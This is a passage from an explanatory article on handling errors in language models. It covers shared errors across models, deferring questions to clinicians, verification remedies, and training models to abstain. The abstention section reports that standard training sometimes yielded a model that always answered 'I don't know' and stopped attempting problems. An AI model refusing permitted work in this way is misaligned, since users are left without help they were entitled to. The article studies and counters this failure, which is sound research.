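Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how many false claims both accepted. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted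 as true were false.

Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some of two models' shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, then separately whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. If both say only that 61 is larger, the test misses the mistake because their answers are consistent, so passing it doesn't establish that the models are right.

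### Deferring to people

Developers often evaluate deferral by assuming that a person who receives a deferred question will do as well as they would have without the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with breathing failure. An AI system, not a language model, predicted which of three conditions each patient had. In one group, it withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and told the clinician it was deferring to them.

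On decisions where the AI was likely to be wrong, clinicians were 62 percent accurate without it, 50 percent when they saw its predictions, and 55 percent when it deferred. The difference between 62 and 55 percent was not statistically significant, but the kind of error changed. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31 percent of the time without the AI and 42 percent when it deferred. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Developers should therefore measure users' accuracy on deferred cases in the workflow those users will have.

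Reviewers also have limited time. In Saketos and colleagues' model, deferred questions join a queue, and the best threshold depends on the queue's length. When the queue makes deferral less worthwhile, the system should accept answers it would otherwise defer. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right, so a developer would still need to estimate q.

### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on what caused the error.

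| Remedy | Best suited to | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Published or recently changed facts | False or outdated pages | A search and the tokens to read the results |
| Code execution | Calculations | A correct calculation for a misread problem | Writing and running a program |
| Formal proof checking | Mathematics and logic | A formal statement that differs from the question | Translating the problem and proof |
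| Independent verifier | Reasoning without an exact check | Errors the verifier shares | At least one more model call |
| Partial answer | Problems the model can only partly solve | Errors in the part it gives | Work left for the user |

Search is the obvious choice for the botanist's birth year because it can supply a fact the model never learned. But the model may rely on a page that is wrong. When Fu and colleagues added false sentences before a question, the model's confidence rose. The developer should therefore check the answers the model gives after searching, rather than counting every search as a success.

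Code execution suits the ten-step word problem. If the model writes the right equations, running them prevents arithmetic errors and takes very little computation. A formal proof checker gives a stronger guarantee, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. However, the model may still prove a different statement from the one the user asked about. Translating an everyday word problem into formal language may also take more work than solving it, so a proof checker makes most sense where an error would have serious consequences.

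A verifier model can judge arguments that neither code nor a proof checker can handle, but its approval is weaker evidence because it can make the same errors as the model it checks. Some questions need two remedies. For a drug dose, a system could search for the amount per kilogram and use code to multiply it by the patient's weight.

### Training a model to stop

A model can also learn to stop when its attempt is going badly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model 1 point for success, 0 for an error, and f points for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". Attempting a problem is worthwhile when the chance of success is above f, so a fallback reward of 0.8 sets the same threshold as a penalty of c = 4.

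Standard training on these rewards sometimes produced a model that always fell back. Such a model makes almost no attempts, so it gets very little feedback that could teach it to try again. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − f) log S + f log(1 − E),

where S is the chance of success and E the chance of an error. Since log S falls without limit as S approaches 0, the model has a strong incentive to keep trying.

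This formula doesn't impose a strict threshold. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a model maximizes the formula by always attempting problems with p of at least f and attempting the others with probability (1 − f)/(1 − p). With f = 0.8, the model would still attempt a problem with a 10 percent chance of success about 22 percent of the time.

On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of problems, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The model also had a higher success rate at a given error rate than one trained with RLCR to state its confidence and given a threshold afterwards. But at the most cautious setting, its success rate was at most 17.8 percent, so at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were correct. At c = 3, that would score slightly worse than declining every problem, though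 far better than guessing on every problem.

The model's written reasoning suggests that it often abstained only after it had started working on a problem. In one example, it found a discrepancy in its derivation and then stopped. The training also carried over to questions from other fields in AbstentionBench. The abstention score there combines how often a model declines the questions it should decline with how often its refusals are justified. It rose from 0.47 at a mild setting to 0.68 at the most cautious one, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.59.

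In mathematics, the model's only fallback was "I don't know", so the experiment does not show whether partial answers help. The closest test of partial answers was Minesweeper, where the model could finish with a safe but incomplete board. A model trained with a fallback reward of 0.5 completed 77.4 percent of boards and hit a mine on 6.0 percent, while a model trained without that reward completed 67.4 percent and hit a mine on 17.0 percent.

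A partial answer to the word problem might give the total after five steps and state that the model could not complete the sixth. This is more useful than a refusal if the first five steps are correct. A developer would need to score those steps separately, because a wrong subtotal can mislead the user even when the answer is marked as incomplete.
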